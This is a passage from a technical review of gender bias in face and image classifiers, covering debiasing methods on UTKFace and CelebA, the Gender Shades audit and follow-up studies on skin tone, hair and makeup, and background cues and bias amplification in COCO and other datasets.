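where the sum runs over both labels *y*′. For a white face, "male" gets a head start of log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2. A network that cannot tell the person's gender gives both labels the same score, and the formula still yields 90% for "male", which is the best prediction that race alone allows. Learning to detect race would reduce the loss no further, but learning to detect gender would. Once training is over, the head start goes away and the classifier uses *η* alone.

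The table gives the results, including those for the method of Sarridis and colleagues for comparison. The bias-aligned figures are calculated from the other two.

| Training method | Race link: unbiased | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting | Age link: unbiased | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 46.5% |
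| Bias-contrastive | 90.3% | 91.8% | 88.8% | 75.7% | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| Bias-balanced | 90.4% | 90.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 80.9% | 76.7% |
| Both losses | 91.0% | 92.8% | 89.2% | 79.1% | 86.5% | 71.7% |
| BAdd | 92.2% | 91.1% | 93.3% | 80.3% | 87.0% | 73.6% |

Both losses close most of the gap for race. On UTKFace, the bias-balanced loss raises accuracy on bias-conflicting faces but lowers it on bias-aligned faces, by about 5 points in the race version and 17 in the age version. Some drop is expected, because a network that stops using race loses a cue that gave the right answer on those faces. Unbiased accuracy averages the two groups, so it can rise even when bias-aligned accuracy falls. A rise in unbiased accuracy therefore doesn't show that the methods leave bias-aligned accuracy unharmed, as Hong and Yang claim when discussing similar results on celebrity portraits.

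A classifier can also score well on an averaged fairness measure and still be inaccurate. Equalized odds, a common fairness measure, takes the difference in accuracy between the two races separately for men and for women, and averages the two differences. The bias-balanced loss reduced this gap from 16.5 points to 1.3. LAFTR, an older method that trains directly for fairness, reduced it to about 3 points, but its unbiased accuracy was only 82.1%, lower than with ordinary training. When Wang and colleagues added a direct penalty for unequal errors to the training, their network collapsed to a gap of zero and an unbiased accuracy of 50%, which is what a classifier gets by giving everyone the same label.

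### Remedies without race labels

Many datasets do not record race, so other methods try to identify the bias attribute without labels for it. Nam and colleagues train a helper network to favour whatever is easiest to learn, on the assumption that this is the bias attribute. They then train a second network with more weight on the images that are difficult for the helper.

Hwang and colleagues found that this method did worse than ordinary training in all four of their UTKFace pairings. With gender as the target and race as the bias, it lowered unbiased accuracy from 88.7% to 77.8%. This may be because race is not the easier cue in this dataset, so the helper network learns gender instead and singles out the wrong faces. However, Wang and colleagues found almost no change when they applied the same method to gender with age as the bias (from 72.2% to 73.0%).

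Hwang and colleagues' method, SelecMix, relies on the same assumption. It uses a helper network to pick pairs of images that appear to differ in the bias attribute, such as two people of the same gender whose images the network rates as very dissimilar, and blends each pair into a new training image. SelecMix raised the score for classifying gender from 74.1% to 77.0% when age was the bias attribute, but made almost no difference when race was. The researchers acknowledge that the method could increase reliance on the bias attribute where the assumption is false, and that it is unclear how to tell beforehand.

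### Weaker links

Most datasets probably contain a weaker link than nine in ten. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested weaker links on UTKFace. Each training set had 10,000 images, split evenly between men and women and between Caucasian people and others. Men outnumbered women by a factor of α among the Caucasian faces, and women outnumbered men by the same factor among the others. With α at 2, 3 and 4, the share of faces that followed the link was 67%, 75% and 80%.

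Unfairness, measured by equalized odds, grew as α rose. The same happened when the researchers linked gender to age instead of race, splitting people at 35. Since the totals for each gender and each group stayed the same, a general shortage of women or of one race cannot explain the trend. Raising α changed only the strength of the link and, unavoidably, the number of faces that didn't fit it.

Park and colleagues also explain why supervised contrastive learning, a popular training method, encourages the shortcut. It trains a network to represent faces of the same gender similarly and faces of different genders differently. If most men in the data are white and most women are not, representing race also separates most men from most women, which lowers the loss. Their proof relies on several approximations. For two genders and two races, it also assumes a link between gender and race of more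 than four to one, which their UTKFace experiments only just reach.

Their remedy is to have the network distinguish each face only from faces of the other gender that share its race, so race cues don't help. Unlike Hong and Yang's contrastive loss, which selects the faces to pull together, this one selects the faces to push apart. In a test on celebrity portraits, the network predicted whether annotators had called the person attractive, with gender as the bias attribute. The full version of the method, which also gives every group equal weight, reduced the fairness gap from 30.5 to 6.5 points, while accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.1%.

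### Newer results on the same benchmark

Researchers still use Hong and Yang's biased versions of UTKFace. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a software package for comparing debiasing methods, includes them as a benchmark. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) uses the age version to test whether computer-generated faces can make up for the missing groups.

For the race version, the BAdd method, published in 2025, has the highest unbiased and bias-conflicting accuracy in the table, but not the highest bias-aligned accuracy. It first trains a separate network to recognise race, then adds that network's description of a face to the gender classifier's own description during training. As with the bias-balanced loss, the classifier is already given the information about race, so it gains little by learning it. BAdd then removes the added description and retrains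 only the last layer. For race, the resulting accuracy is similar on both groups, at 91.1% on bias-aligned faces and 93.3% on bias-conflicting ones.

The age version remains harder. Wang and colleagues' own method also adjusts the label scores for each combination of gender and age group, but it learns how large the adjustments should be instead of calculating them from the training counts. It raised worst-group accuracy from 6.5% to 61.2%, while showing the rare groups more often raised it only to 16.7%. No method discussed here gets unbiased accuracy much above 80% in the age version, probably because a small child's gender is often impossible to see in a 64-pixel photograph.

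In all of these experiments, researchers created the link between gender and race by deleting photographs. Some newer work keeps a dataset's existing imbalances. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026) predicts age in years from UTKFace images, with the five ethnicity groups as the bias attribute. Of its 17,620 training images, 10,222 show White people.

Sarridis and colleagues also trained gender classifiers on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, without altering it. About two thirds of the women in CelebA wear heavy makeup, and almost none of the men do. An ordinary classifier had an unbiased accuracy of 93.0% across the four combinations of gender and makeup, but only 86.7% on bias-conflicting faces, such as those of women without heavy makeup. BAdd raised accuracy on the bias-conflicting faces to 92.7%. A gender classifier can therefore learn a shortcut from photographs that nobody selected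 to create one, although the cue here is makeup, not race.

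## Commercial gender classifiers and darker-skinned women: is skin tone the cause?

In the experiments above, networks relied on race because researchers had built training sets in which race predicted gender. The same shortcut could explain why commercial gender classifiers have made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on anyone else. But the companies did not describe their training data, so outsiders have had to infer the cause from how the classifiers respond to different photographs.

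### Error rates on 1,270 parliamentarians

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered in April and May 2017. Existing test sets were poorly suited to comparing skin types, because about 80% of the people in one (IJB-A) and 86% in another (Adience) had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments have many women and typical skin tones differ widely between the African and Nordic countries.

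A dermatologist assigned each portrait to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which was originally based on how skin reacts to the sun. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The gender labels came from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. The table shows the share of each group that the classifiers misclassified.

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
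| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines the error rate as 1 minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of wrong answers among the faces that received a given label. That must be a slip, because the rates add up to the overall figures only if they are shares of each group.)

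The results for Face++ are the best evidence about the cause. It misclassified darker men about as rarely as lighter men, and nearly all its mistakes on darker people were women classified as men. If the cause were that dark faces are harder to make out in photographs, because default camera settings suit lighter skin, Face++ should have had trouble with darker men too. Either something about these women counted as evidence of a man, or the classifier tended to answer "man" in uncertain cases. Microsoft's and IBM's classifiers also made more mistakes on darker men than on lighter men, so poor visibility could be part of the explanation for them.

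Image quality was another possible cause, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the 437 South African portraits, which were similar in quality to the European ones and included people with both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker women, and IBM misclassified 33.1%. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the error rates for that group are imprecise, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

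The researchers concluded that image quality did not fully explain the gap, but they did not conclude that skin tone was the cause. They wrote that darker skin might be correlated with facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that were less common in the companies' training data.

### What the companies changed

All three companies released new versions. In June 2018, Microsoft announced that it had cut errors on darker-skinned men and women by a factor of up to 20, and errors on all women by a factor of nine. It emphasised training data, which it said should vary in hairstyle, jewellery and eyewear as well as skin tone.

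A second audit in August 2018 used the same portraits. The error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. (IBM had reported 3.5% from its own replication, but counted only answers in which the classifier was at least 99% confident.) Amazon's classifier, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker women. Given the lower error rates on the same portraits, most of the portraits must have contained enough information to classify the women correctly, so the original errors were mostly due to the classifiers.

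These results are now historical. Microsoft stopped offering gender prediction to new customers in June 2022 and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023, to stop using it. IBM no longer makes facial analysis software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The League, which Buolamwini founded, has also stopped distributing the portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them.

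### Lightening the skin in the portraits

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM Research (2018) tested whether skin tone itself changed a classifier's answers. They used the August 2018 version of IBM's classifier, which gave each face a score from 0 to 1 and labelled it "man" if the score was above 0.5. The original dataset's terms of use led them to gather their own 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments. The classifier was correct for 82.5% of the darker women, 98.5% of the lighter women and more than 99% of the men in each group.

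To edit the skin, the researchers described each pixel by one number for brightness and two for colour. The colour numbers hardly differed between light and dark skin, so the researchers changed only the brightness. Their simpler method, a luminance shift, adds the same amount to the brightness of every skin pixel, so that the most common brightness moves to a new value. The results often look artificial.

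The other method, optimal transport, gives the skin the same distribution of brightness values as the skin in another portrait, while changing the image as little as possible. If *I* is the brightness of the original image, *μ*(*I*′) is the distribution of skin brightness in an edited version *I*′, and *μ*′ is the distribution in the other portrait, the method finds

*I*\* = arg min ‖*I* − *I*′‖₂, subject to *μ*(*I*′) = *μ*′

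This looks more realistic but takes up to a minute per image, so the researchers used only ten portraits as targets. For each person, they compared the original score with the average score of the edited versions.

| Result | Luminance shift | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darker women whose score changed by no more than 0.1 after lightening | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Darker women classified correctly only after lightening (of 212) | 5 | 9 |
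| Lighter women whose score changed by no more than 0.1 after darkening | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| Lighter women misclassified only after darkening (of 296) | 0 | 2 |

Skin brightness seems to explain some of the accuracy gap between darker and lighter women, but most of the gap remains. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect, which is a little too strong. The classifier had been wrong about roughly 35 of the 212 darker women, so lightening could help only those. It corrected about one in seven of these mistakes with the first method and one in four with the second, which is 2.4 or 4.2 percentage points of the 16-point gap.

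In *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2019), Muthukumar repeated the test on DEX, an open-source classifier. The experiment left out 35 of the 212 portraits of darker women and 25 of the 296 of lighter women because the face detectors used to prepare the images found no face in them. Lightening the skin in the remaining 177 portraits of darker women corrected the classification of 8 or 10 of them, depending on the method. Both methods moved the average score slightly towards "woman", a shift just large enough to be statistically significant. Muthukumar described the findings as initial evidence and acknowledged that the edits do not account for lighting or for how skin tone varies across a face.

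Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, found an effect in the same direction. When they edited skin colour, several commercial and non-commercial classifiers tended to predict that people with lighter skin were more feminine. They also point out that skin varies in hue, from red to yellow, as well as in lightness. Muthukumar did not edit hue and so could not detect any effect of it.

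These findings are compatible because a classifier can be sensitive to skin tone even if skin tone causes few of its mistakes. A small shift towards "man" changes the answer only for faces near the boundary between the two labels, and few of the darker-skinned women's faces were. IBM's classifier was extremely confident about almost all of them, including those it got wrong.

### Hair, lips and makeup

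Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair, as did all the men in the dataset. They labelled every woman's hair as short or long and compared the accuracy of IBM's classifier on the two groups.

| Women | Short hair | Long hair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darker-skinned | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter-skinned | 90% | 99.5% |

About 72% of the darker women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter women. This difference must account for part of the gap, but darker women also did worse than lighter women with hair of the same length. If the darker women had short hair only as often as the lighter women, the figures in the table imply that accuracy on them would rise from about 80% to 84%, while accuracy on lighter women would be about 95%. (This is a rough estimate, because the table does not quite match the overall accuracies reported for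 the same classifier.)

To remove hair from the comparison, the researchers cropped the portraits to show only the face and trained new classifiers to work with cropped faces. One, using facial features extracted by IBM's software, was correct for 66.3% of darker women and 80.6% of lighter women. Another, using features from a more modern network, was correct for 82.5% and 97.6%, respectively. Since the gap persisted, they concluded that hair length was not the cause.

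The experiment shows only that a gap can arise without hair, because a classifier given images without hair has to use something else. It does not rule out that IBM's commercial classifier, which was given images with hair, used it. That classifier's much lower accuracy on short-haired women suggests that it used hair, or something correlated with it.

Finally, the researchers looked for the parts of a face that a classifier treats as sufficient evidence of gender. They could not inspect IBM's commercial classifier, so they trained a small network of their own on CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits. For each portrait *X*, they searched for a stripped-down image Δ that would get the same label on its own. The search minimises

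*c* · *f*(*X*, Δ) + *β*‖Δ‖₁ + ‖Δ‖₂²

The first term is low when the network confidently gives Δ the same label as *X*. The other two grow with the amount of image content in Δ, so the search discards whatever is not needed for that label. The constants *c* and *β* set the balance between keeping the label and removing content.

The lips, eyes and cheeks were the main features that remained for women, and the nose and forehead for men. The women's lips often looked pink or red. Muthukumar and colleagues suggest that the network learned to treat makeup as a sign of a woman because celebrities wear more of it. They also suggest that differences in lip, eye and cheek structure between women of European and African descent lead to the unequal errors.

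This is the least certain of their findings. The explanations come from faces that the network classified correctly, so they do not show why it misclassified others. No one added or removed lipstick to see whether the label changed. Still, the suggestion about makeup fits the results of Sarridis and colleagues, whose ordinary gender classifier trained on CelebA did worse on faces that did not fit the usual correlation between gender and heavy makeup.

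### Matched faces from an image generator

It is hard to change the length of someone's hair in a photograph without changing anything else, so Balakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon Web Services used StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. They generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate attributes such as skin tone, hair length and gender. From the ratings, they calculated the direction of change in the numbers that most alters each attribute.

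Following the direction for shorter hair also made the faces look more masculine. The researchers therefore adjusted each direction to be perpendicular to the original directions for the other attributes. If **n**ₖ is the original direction for attribute *k*, the adjusted direction **v**ⱼ for attribute *j* satisfies **v**ⱼ · **n**ₖ = 0 for every other attribute *k*. They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, and everything else as similar as possible.

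Human raters judged all 8,000 images, with five ratings per attribute. The researchers used these ratings, not the generator's settings, to classify each face as a man or a woman. They discarded faces that looked fake or were ambiguous in gender, skin tone or hair length, which left 5,713. They also removed children and teenagers to match the parliamentarians, which left 5,335.

The classifiers were two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a collection of 108,501 Flickr photographs that Kärkkäinen and Joo assembled to represent seven racial groups more evenly. On a copy of the parliamentarians' portraits, both made the most mistakes on darker women, as the commercial classifiers had. On the generated faces, both made more mistakes on women with shorter hair, but their error rates did not differ consistently between lighter and darker faces of the same gender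 and hair length.

The matching was imperfect, so the researchers also used a logistic regression to separate the effects of the attributes:

log [*P*(error) / (1 − *P*(error))] = *β*₀ + Σ *β*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here each of the 17 variables *x*ⱼ is 1 if raters said the face had attribute *j* (such as dark skin) and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *β*ⱼ is the change in the log odds of an error when a face has that attribute and the others stay the same. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible.

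A developer going by the portraits might add more photographs of darker-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead recommend adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, because they think the apparent bias against darker-skinned women came from the classifiers' use of hair length.

Their explanation depends on how strongly hair length correlates with skin tone in the portraits. They write that almost none of the lighter-skinned women had short hair, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues put the figure at 46%. The two teams must have defined short hair very differently. Under a stricter definition, very short hair might explain more of the gap than the simple comparison above suggests, but there would be very few lighter-skinned women with short hair to compare.

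The regression also gives causal effects only if it includes every attribute that matters. For example, the generator tended to give dark-skinned women earrings, which the raters did not record. If the classifiers associated earrings with women, the earrings would have improved accuracy on darker-skinned women and could have hidden a harmful effect of dark skin. Similarly, hair length may have seemed to make no difference for men because the generator sometimes added beards to long-haired men.

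A bigger gap in the evidence concerns face shape. StyleGAN2 tends to produce Caucasian-looking faces, and darkening such a face does not necessarily give it the features of a woman from Rwanda or Senegal. If classifiers have trouble with those features, an experiment that changes only skin tone will not show it. The edits to the parliamentarians' portraits have the same limitation.

The researchers tested their own networks so that others could retrain them and check the results, but this means the findings may not apply to commercial classifiers. Both this team and Muthukumar's worked for companies with a stake in the answer. IBM's classifier was in the original audit, and the Algorithmic Justice League notes that later research found similar disparities in Amazon's.

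### Shortcuts, scarce examples and unbalanced tests

A classifier that treats short hair as a sign of a man has learned a shortcut that can lead it to misclassify short-haired women of any race. This shortcut looks like skin-tone bias only when short hair is more common among the darker-skinned women in the test set than among the lighter-skinned women. The classifier may also, or instead, have been trained on too few darker-skinned women to learn how gender appears in their faces.

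A gap remained when networks were trained on a more balanced dataset, which suggests that scarcity is not the whole explanation. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) trained five networks on that dataset, FairFace, and tested them on other FairFace photographs. Like most later studies, it grouped people by race instead of skin type. Most of the networks were about 91% accurate overall, but all five did worst on Black women, averaging 74.9%.

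The training set contained 6,137 Black women and 6,096 Black men, so a network could not have learned from these numbers that Black people are usually men. The number of photographs also does not explain which women the networks recognised best. The set included only 2,847 Middle Eastern women, fewer than half the number of Black women, yet the networks recognised them more accurately than any other group of women except Latino women. The networks may have needed fewer examples because Middle Eastern women resemble women from other groups in the dataset. Krishnan and colleagues compared the positions of facial landmarks and suggested that differences in bone structure could explain the poor results for Black women. This agrees with what Muthukumar and colleagues proposed, but is still a hypothesis.

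Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, trained the same kind of network on UTKFace, FairFace and BalancedFace. They built BalancedFace from the other two datasets and additional photographs, aiming to equalise 189 combinations of age, race and gender. The table gives each group's recall, the share of its members whose gender the network identified correctly.

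| Training set | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UTKFace | 55.0% | 92.5% | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| FairFace | 65.0% | 75.8% | 79.2% | 74.7% |
| BalancedFace | 72.1% | 73.5% | 78.5% | 76.0% |

The researchers present this as evidence that balanced data make a classifier fairer, and the gap between Black women and Black men almost disappeared. But from UTKFace to BalancedFace, recall rose by 17 points for Black women and fell by 19 for Black men, so the average of the two went from 73.8% to 72.8%. The more balanced data seem to have made the network answer "man" less often for Black faces, without making it better at telling Black women from Black men.

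A link between race and gender in UTKFace probably did not cause this tendency. In the part of the dataset that Krishnan and colleagues used for training, women made up 42% of the Black people and 37% of the white people, so a network that relied on these proportions would answer "man" more often for white faces than for Black faces. This training data differs from that in the experiments where researchers deliberately linked gender to race.

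Bahiru and colleagues appear to have tested each network on held-out photographs from its own dataset, so some of the difference between datasets may come from how difficult those photographs are. The networks were also much less accurate than the best commercial classifiers of 2018, partly because the researchers trained only the final layers.

### Results from 2026

Large gaps still occur in some widely used open-source software. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on computer-generated faces and found that they misclassified women disproportionately often, whatever their race. On faces from one image generator, InsightFace correctly classified 84.8% of the women generated as "happy" but only 28.5% of those generated as "unhappy". For DeepFace, the figures were 68.7% and 11.3%. Both classifiers may have learned to associate smiling with women, although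 the generator could also have changed other features along with the expression. A classifier trained on FairFace was more consistent across women with different attributes.

Other tests have had better results. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), the FairFace classifier and CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, were both over 99% accurate on the gender of 1,832 generated faces, and DeepFace was 93% accurate. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), the FairFace classifier was 97% accurate on photographs of real people. These are overall figures, however, and the original audit showed that a classifier can have high overall accuracy and still do much worse on some groups.

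General-purpose models can now also classify gender on request. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of several models that answer questions about images, using 2,000 FairFace photographs with equal numbers from each combination of race and gender. When the photographs were cropped tightly around the face, some families of models were biased towards "man" and others towards "woman". Training on photographs of people therefore does not inevitably produce a bias towards "man".

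None of the tests on FairFace can settle how well gender classifiers work on the darkest skin, because the dataset is balanced by race but not by skin tone. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to sort the faces in several common datasets on a ten-point scale from light to dark. FairFace had a reasonable number of faces at points 3 to 5, but none of the datasets had many at points 6 to 10.

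## Gender predicted from the objects, colours and background of a photograph

The gender classifiers described so far worked mostly from faces. An ordinary photograph also shows a setting, such as a kitchen, a street or a sports field, and a network can predict gender from the setting if men and women tend to appear in different ones. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured how much of this information two widely used collections of everyday photographs contain. They define a gender artifact as a visual cue that is correlated with the gender label, that a classifier can learn and that a person can interpret.

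The two collections are COCO, whose gender labels come from words such as "man" and "woman" in the captions, and OpenImages, whose labels come from annotators' impressions. Men make up 69.2% of the labelled people in COCO and 62.9% in OpenImages.

### Hiding the person

In each experiment, Meister and colleagues removed some of the information from every photograph, trained a new classifier on what remained and tested it on photographs altered in the same way. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher "female" score to a random picture of a woman than to a random picture of a man. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, even if the dataset has many more men than women.

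| What the classifier received | AUC on COCO |
| --- | --- |
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's exact outline blacked out | 79.6% |
| A list of which of 80 kinds of object are present | 75.4% |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle around the person blacked out | 70.8% |
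| The photograph shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels | 59.2% |
| A white rectangle showing only the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Blacking out a person's exact outline leaves a silhouette that can reveal hair or a skirt, so blacking out a rectangle around the person is a better test of the background. The rectangle still shows how large the person is, which is a cue to gender because women in COCO fill 18% of the picture on average and men 13%.

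The objects most useful for predicting "male" included skateboards, ties and snowboards, and those for "female" included hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears. A rectangle over the person would hide the objects they wear or carry, which may be why the object list did better than the masked photograph. As for colour, Meister and colleagues suggest that many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are close to the camera and have lighter skin.

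The links also appear in OpenImages, where a classifier trained on COCO photographs with the rectangle blacked out had an AUC of 60.7% on photographs masked in the same way. Balancing the numbers of men and women made little difference. *Balancing the Picture* (Smith, Farinha and colleagues, 2023) also blacked out the people in COCO and got a lower AUC on that dataset, 63.4%, but its classifier reached only 71.9% with the people visible, so it was probably weaker to begin with.

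These classifiers used the setting because they had little other information. When the person is visible, adding the setting barely raises the AUC (from 92.7% to 93.4%), although a network might still use it. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, tried to measure how much a network does so, using a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the pixels. It assigned 38% of the credit for one network's gender predictions to pixels outside the person. But when they blacked out the whole rectangle around the person, the method still assigned nearly half of the credit to the rectangle, so the 38% may not be a reliable measure of how much the network used the setting.

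When the person in a picture gives no clue to their gender, newer models lean strongly towards guessing "male", though the setting also affects the guess. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on generated pictures of faceless workers. Three of the four almost never mentioned gender when asked what the person was doing. When they had to guess the gender, all four called hairdressers men in 88% to 97% of the pictures, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. They called construction workers men every time, but nurses only 33% to 58% of the time.

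### Four benchmarks for gender bias

A common way to test a vision-language model for gender bias is to compare its responses to photographs of men and of women. If the settings of the photographs also differ, the comparison mixes the effect of gender with the effect of setting. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in four benchmarks: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. They balanced the numbers of men and women and trained separate classifiers to predict gender from four kinds of information. For colour, they shrank each photograph to 8 × 8 pixels, and for lighting, they did the same but kept only the brightness. For objects, they used a list from an object detector, and for the background, they blacked out the person. The table gives the accuracy of each classifier. Guessing would score 50%.

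| Benchmark | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO-gender | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

Objects were the strongest cue in all four benchmarks, but their lead over the background is probably exaggerated. A photograph of the background also shows the background objects, so a perfect classifier should be able to learn from it anything it could learn from a list of those objects. But COCO-gender has only 1,568 pictures of women, very few for learning to recognise objects from pixels, whereas the object detector had already learned this from other data. The list may also include things on or in front of the person, which aren't part of the background.

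### Bias scores after changes to the photographs

The setting of a photograph can produce a gender bias score even when the model doesn't use gender. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can this person work in a team?" for 60% of photographs taken on sports fields and 40% of all others, whatever the person's gender. If 70% of the men but only 30% of the women are on sports fields, the model answers "yes" for 54% of the men and 46% of the women, a gap of 8 percentage points.

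Hirota and colleagues used this kind of gap, the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women, to score models' answers to questions about personality, skills and suitable occupations. They then shifted the pictures' hues, changed the brightness, blacked out 10% to 30% of the objects or blurred the background, and recalculated the gap. People shown a sample of the altered pictures still assigned the original gender almost every time.

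| Model and benchmark | Change to the photographs | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | Weak background blur | −1.13 | −3.01 | 166% |
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | Weak background blur | −0.92 | −2.53 | 175% |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 10% of objects hidden | 0.65 | 0.92 | 41% |
| LLaVA-1.5, FACET | 30% of objects hidden | −1.62 | −0.73 | 55% |
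| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | Strong brightness change | −1.13 | −1.04 | 8% |

The percentages are large partly because the original gaps are small. A change of 175% is a shift of about 1.6 points, which is still enough to change comparisons between models. With objects hidden, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model on FACET to the second most biased, but its original lead over the next model was only 0.03 points, and the ranking left out a model whose gap was almost zero.

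The researchers also tested image search with five models of the CLIP type. For each gender-neutral search, such as "a photo of a doctor", they took the 1,000 best matches from a balanced set and calculated

MaxSkew = log (*s* / 0.5)

where *s* is the share of the more common gender. A score of 0.18 corresponds to about 60% of one gender. Blurring the backgrounds in PHASE raised one model's score from 0.18 to 0.25, or about 64%.

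Hirota and colleagues conclude that current bias scores often reflect spurious features instead of gender bias, but their main measure ignores whether a score went up or down. Hiding 10% of the objects lowered the CLIP models' scores in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, as one would expect if the objects had been adding to the measured bias. Weakly blurring the background raised the score in all 20. Backgrounds therefore do not seem to have inflated the published scores. Blurring them may give the person, and hence the person's gender, more influence on the model.

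It is also uncertain how much of each change in score comes from the feature's link to gender. Changing the brightness had little effect, which could be because brightness is hardly linked to gender in three of the benchmarks, or because a modest change in brightness is a much milder edit than a black patch. Across models and benchmarks, altering a feature tended to change the score more when the feature predicted gender better, with a correlation of 0.31 for the question-answering models and 0.54 for the CLIP models.

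Smith and colleagues demonstrated the problem without altering any pictures. They built a search tool that compares captions by the words they share, after replacing every gendered word with a neutral one. The tool had no information about gender, yet its MaxSkew for the top 25 results on COCO was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for CLIP and 0.15 for random results. With equal numbers of men and women, the tool still scored 0.25 and CLIP 0.24. A score like CLIP's is therefore evidence of unequal search results, but not proof that a model responds to gender.

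### When gender influences the predicted activity or object

The influence can also run the other way, from the person's gender to the predicted activity or object. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found that women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training part of imSitu, a dataset of activities, but 84% in a trained model's predictions. They called this bias amplification. If *c*(*o*, *g*) is the number of pictures that combine activity or object *o* with gender *g*, the bias of *o* towards *g* is

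*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / Σ *c*(*o*, *g*′)

where the sum runs over both genders. For every pair with a bias above one half in the training data, they subtracted that bias from the bias in the predictions, then added up the differences and divided by the number of activities or objects. The average amplification was 0.050 for imSitu and 0.036 for COCO.

This measure does not show which prediction influenced the other, because the model predicted both gender and the activity or object. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) re-examined the COCO predictions. Men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the training data and 83% in the predictions. The model detected keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, but it labelled too many of the people with keyboards as men. Either the keyboard influenced the gender prediction, or the model predicted "man" too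 often regardless of the object.

A general preference for "man" explains most of the COCO result. The model labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when 71.2% were. After Wang and Russakovsky adjusted its threshold to make these shares match, amplification on the test images fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, which adjusts the predictions to keep each object's gender ratio close to the one in the training data, had reduced it only to 0.021. This preference cannot explain the cooking result, however, because there the share of women rose.

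Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, avoided the ambiguity by training networks to predict only objects or activities. They then trained another network, the attacker, to predict the person's gender from those predictions. For comparison, they trained a second attacker on the correct labels, with random errors added to make them as inaccurate as the predictions. Amplification is the difference between the two attackers' accuracies.

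| Training data | From labels with random errors | From the network's predictions | Amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO, original | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

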